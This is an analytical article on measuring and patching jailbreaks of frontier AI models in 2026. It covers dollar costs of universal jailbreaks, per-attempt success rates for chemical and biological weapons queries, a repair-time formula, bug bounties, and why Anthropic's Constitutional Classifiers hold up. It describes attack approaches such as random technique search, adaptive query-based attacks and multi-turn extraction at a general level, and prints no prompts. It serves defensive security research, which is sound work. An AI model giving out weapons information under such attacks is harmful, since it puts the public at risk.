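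FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard measures the cost of jailbreaking each model in dollars, from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for those last two models or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the result was not limited to one generation of models.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If about one in 330 combinations of techniques were universal, FAR.AI's 1,000 random draws would still have a 5% chance of finding none. The true cost could be close to this bound or far above it.

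FAR.AI's figure for Claude is over 40 times what UK AISI spent on breaking Anthropic's classifiers, but the two organisations measured different things on different systems. FAR.AI priced a random search by an unskilled attacker and deliberately left out attacks that learn from the target's replies, including UK AISI's. UK AISI counted the cost of its queries but not the months of expert work. Neither figure is the price of the cheapest possible attack.

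The same models can also look much weaker under a different definition of success. In the same month, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had obtained biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's zeros, because FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, while a single harmful answer is enough to show that a chatbot isn't fully resistant.

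Newer results cover the models released in November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These low figures are for a single attempt, and attackers can make many. Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. About a quarter of the entrants succeeded at least once, and 2.8% of all attempts worked. That rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

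### Finding and fixing breaks

A company that expects its defences to fail can still limit how long each failure lasts. Suppose attackers take F days to find a universal jailbreak and the company takes R days to fix it, after which the search starts again. The system is then open for this share of the time:

R / (F + R)

If attackers take 30 days to find a new jailbreak and the company takes 30 days to fix it, the system is open to attack half the time. Cutting the repair time to 3 days reduces that to 9%. The company could get the same result by making jailbreaks take ten times as long to find, but that is probably much harder.

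The calculation assumes that the company knows about the jailbreak. Attackers can go on using one they keep to themselves, so developers need other people to find and report it. Bug bounties pay people to do this, and outside testers do it under contract or agreement. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of UK AISI's red team described finding attacks on GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and Constitutional Classifiers, then working with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them. Outside testing can be quick. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, reported its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

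Account monitoring makes long searches riskier for the attacker, and it can also reveal jailbreaks that nobody reports.

Some evidence suggests that patching works against known attacks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports tests by 0DIN, a bug-bounty company with a commercial interest in the subject. 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. All 11 predated Fable 5 and worked on its first day. The count of 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. The fall from 130 to 11 is a large improvement, but it shows only that old attacks had stopped working.

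Other companies can apparently catch up quickly too. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 scored 93.31 at its high setting. A vendor's composite score is weak evidence of how well a model would resist a determined attacker, but a rise of this size suggests that the earlier weakness was fixable. DeepSeek, by contrast, released a new model that could still be broken by a public jailbreak for the old one.

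Companies also have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, because many reports arrive at once. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale could also help companies and governments agree on how urgent a jailbreak is. They had not agreed on this in June, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over what Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as Willison noted.

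### Stronger, narrower, hidden or updated?

Constitutional Classifiers are stronger than most published defences in at least one respect. They are trained on a very wide range of disguised requests, and the newer version can compare an answer with the question that produced it, while a small filter that reads only the prompt has much less information to use. But the first version withstood human attackers for a long time, and this turned out to be a poor predictor of how it would do against a good automated search.

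The classifiers described in both papers also cover only a few kinds of weapon, and few honest users need the information they restrict. UK AISI found that it was often much easier to jailbreak models on subjects other than biological misuse, and suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. Researchers usually test academic defences on a much broader mixture of requests, from drugs to threatening letters. Constitutional Classifiers might outperform circuit breakers by less if both had to cover the same requests, whether only those about nerve agents or everything in HarmBench.

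The standard for success is also narrow. Anthropic asks whether one technique can extract detailed answers to a whole set of questions, because an amateur building a weapon would need many correct answers. That standard is sensible for preventing catastrophes, but many academic defences count as broken when separate attacks succeed on separate requests, which is much easier for the attacker.

Secrecy probably helps too. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' weights and some details of their training private. It argues that its probe is hard to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate the model's internal states. That may be true only while the weights stay private, since similar detectors failed against attackers who had access to the weights.

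UK AISI's attack showed that secrecy isn't enough to stop a skilled team. However, the team had to send hundreds of thousands of queries, partly because it learned so little from each reply. A company can notice that many queries, so secrecy and account monitoring work better together than alone.

Constant updating may be the most important difference. Anthropic described the first version in January 2025 and a much-changed replacement in January 2026, and UK AISI announced its automated break of the first version in February 2026. No single version has therefore survived long without changes or a known break. Anthropic's programme of testing and repair has lasted, and the company can replace the defence on its own servers. Academic researchers usually publish a defence once and move on, so when someone breaks it, it stays broken.

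The published tests don't show how much each of these factors contributes, because they all changed together. Researchers could learn more by freezing one version of the classifiers and paying people to attack it for another year, or by giving a trusted team the weights to see how much harder the attack is without them. They could also train the same kind of classifier to cover a much wider range of requests and measure how quickly its performance falls.

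Anthropic seems to think its current filters, even with regular updates, aren't good enough for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from jailbreaking it, but also deprives honest users of it.
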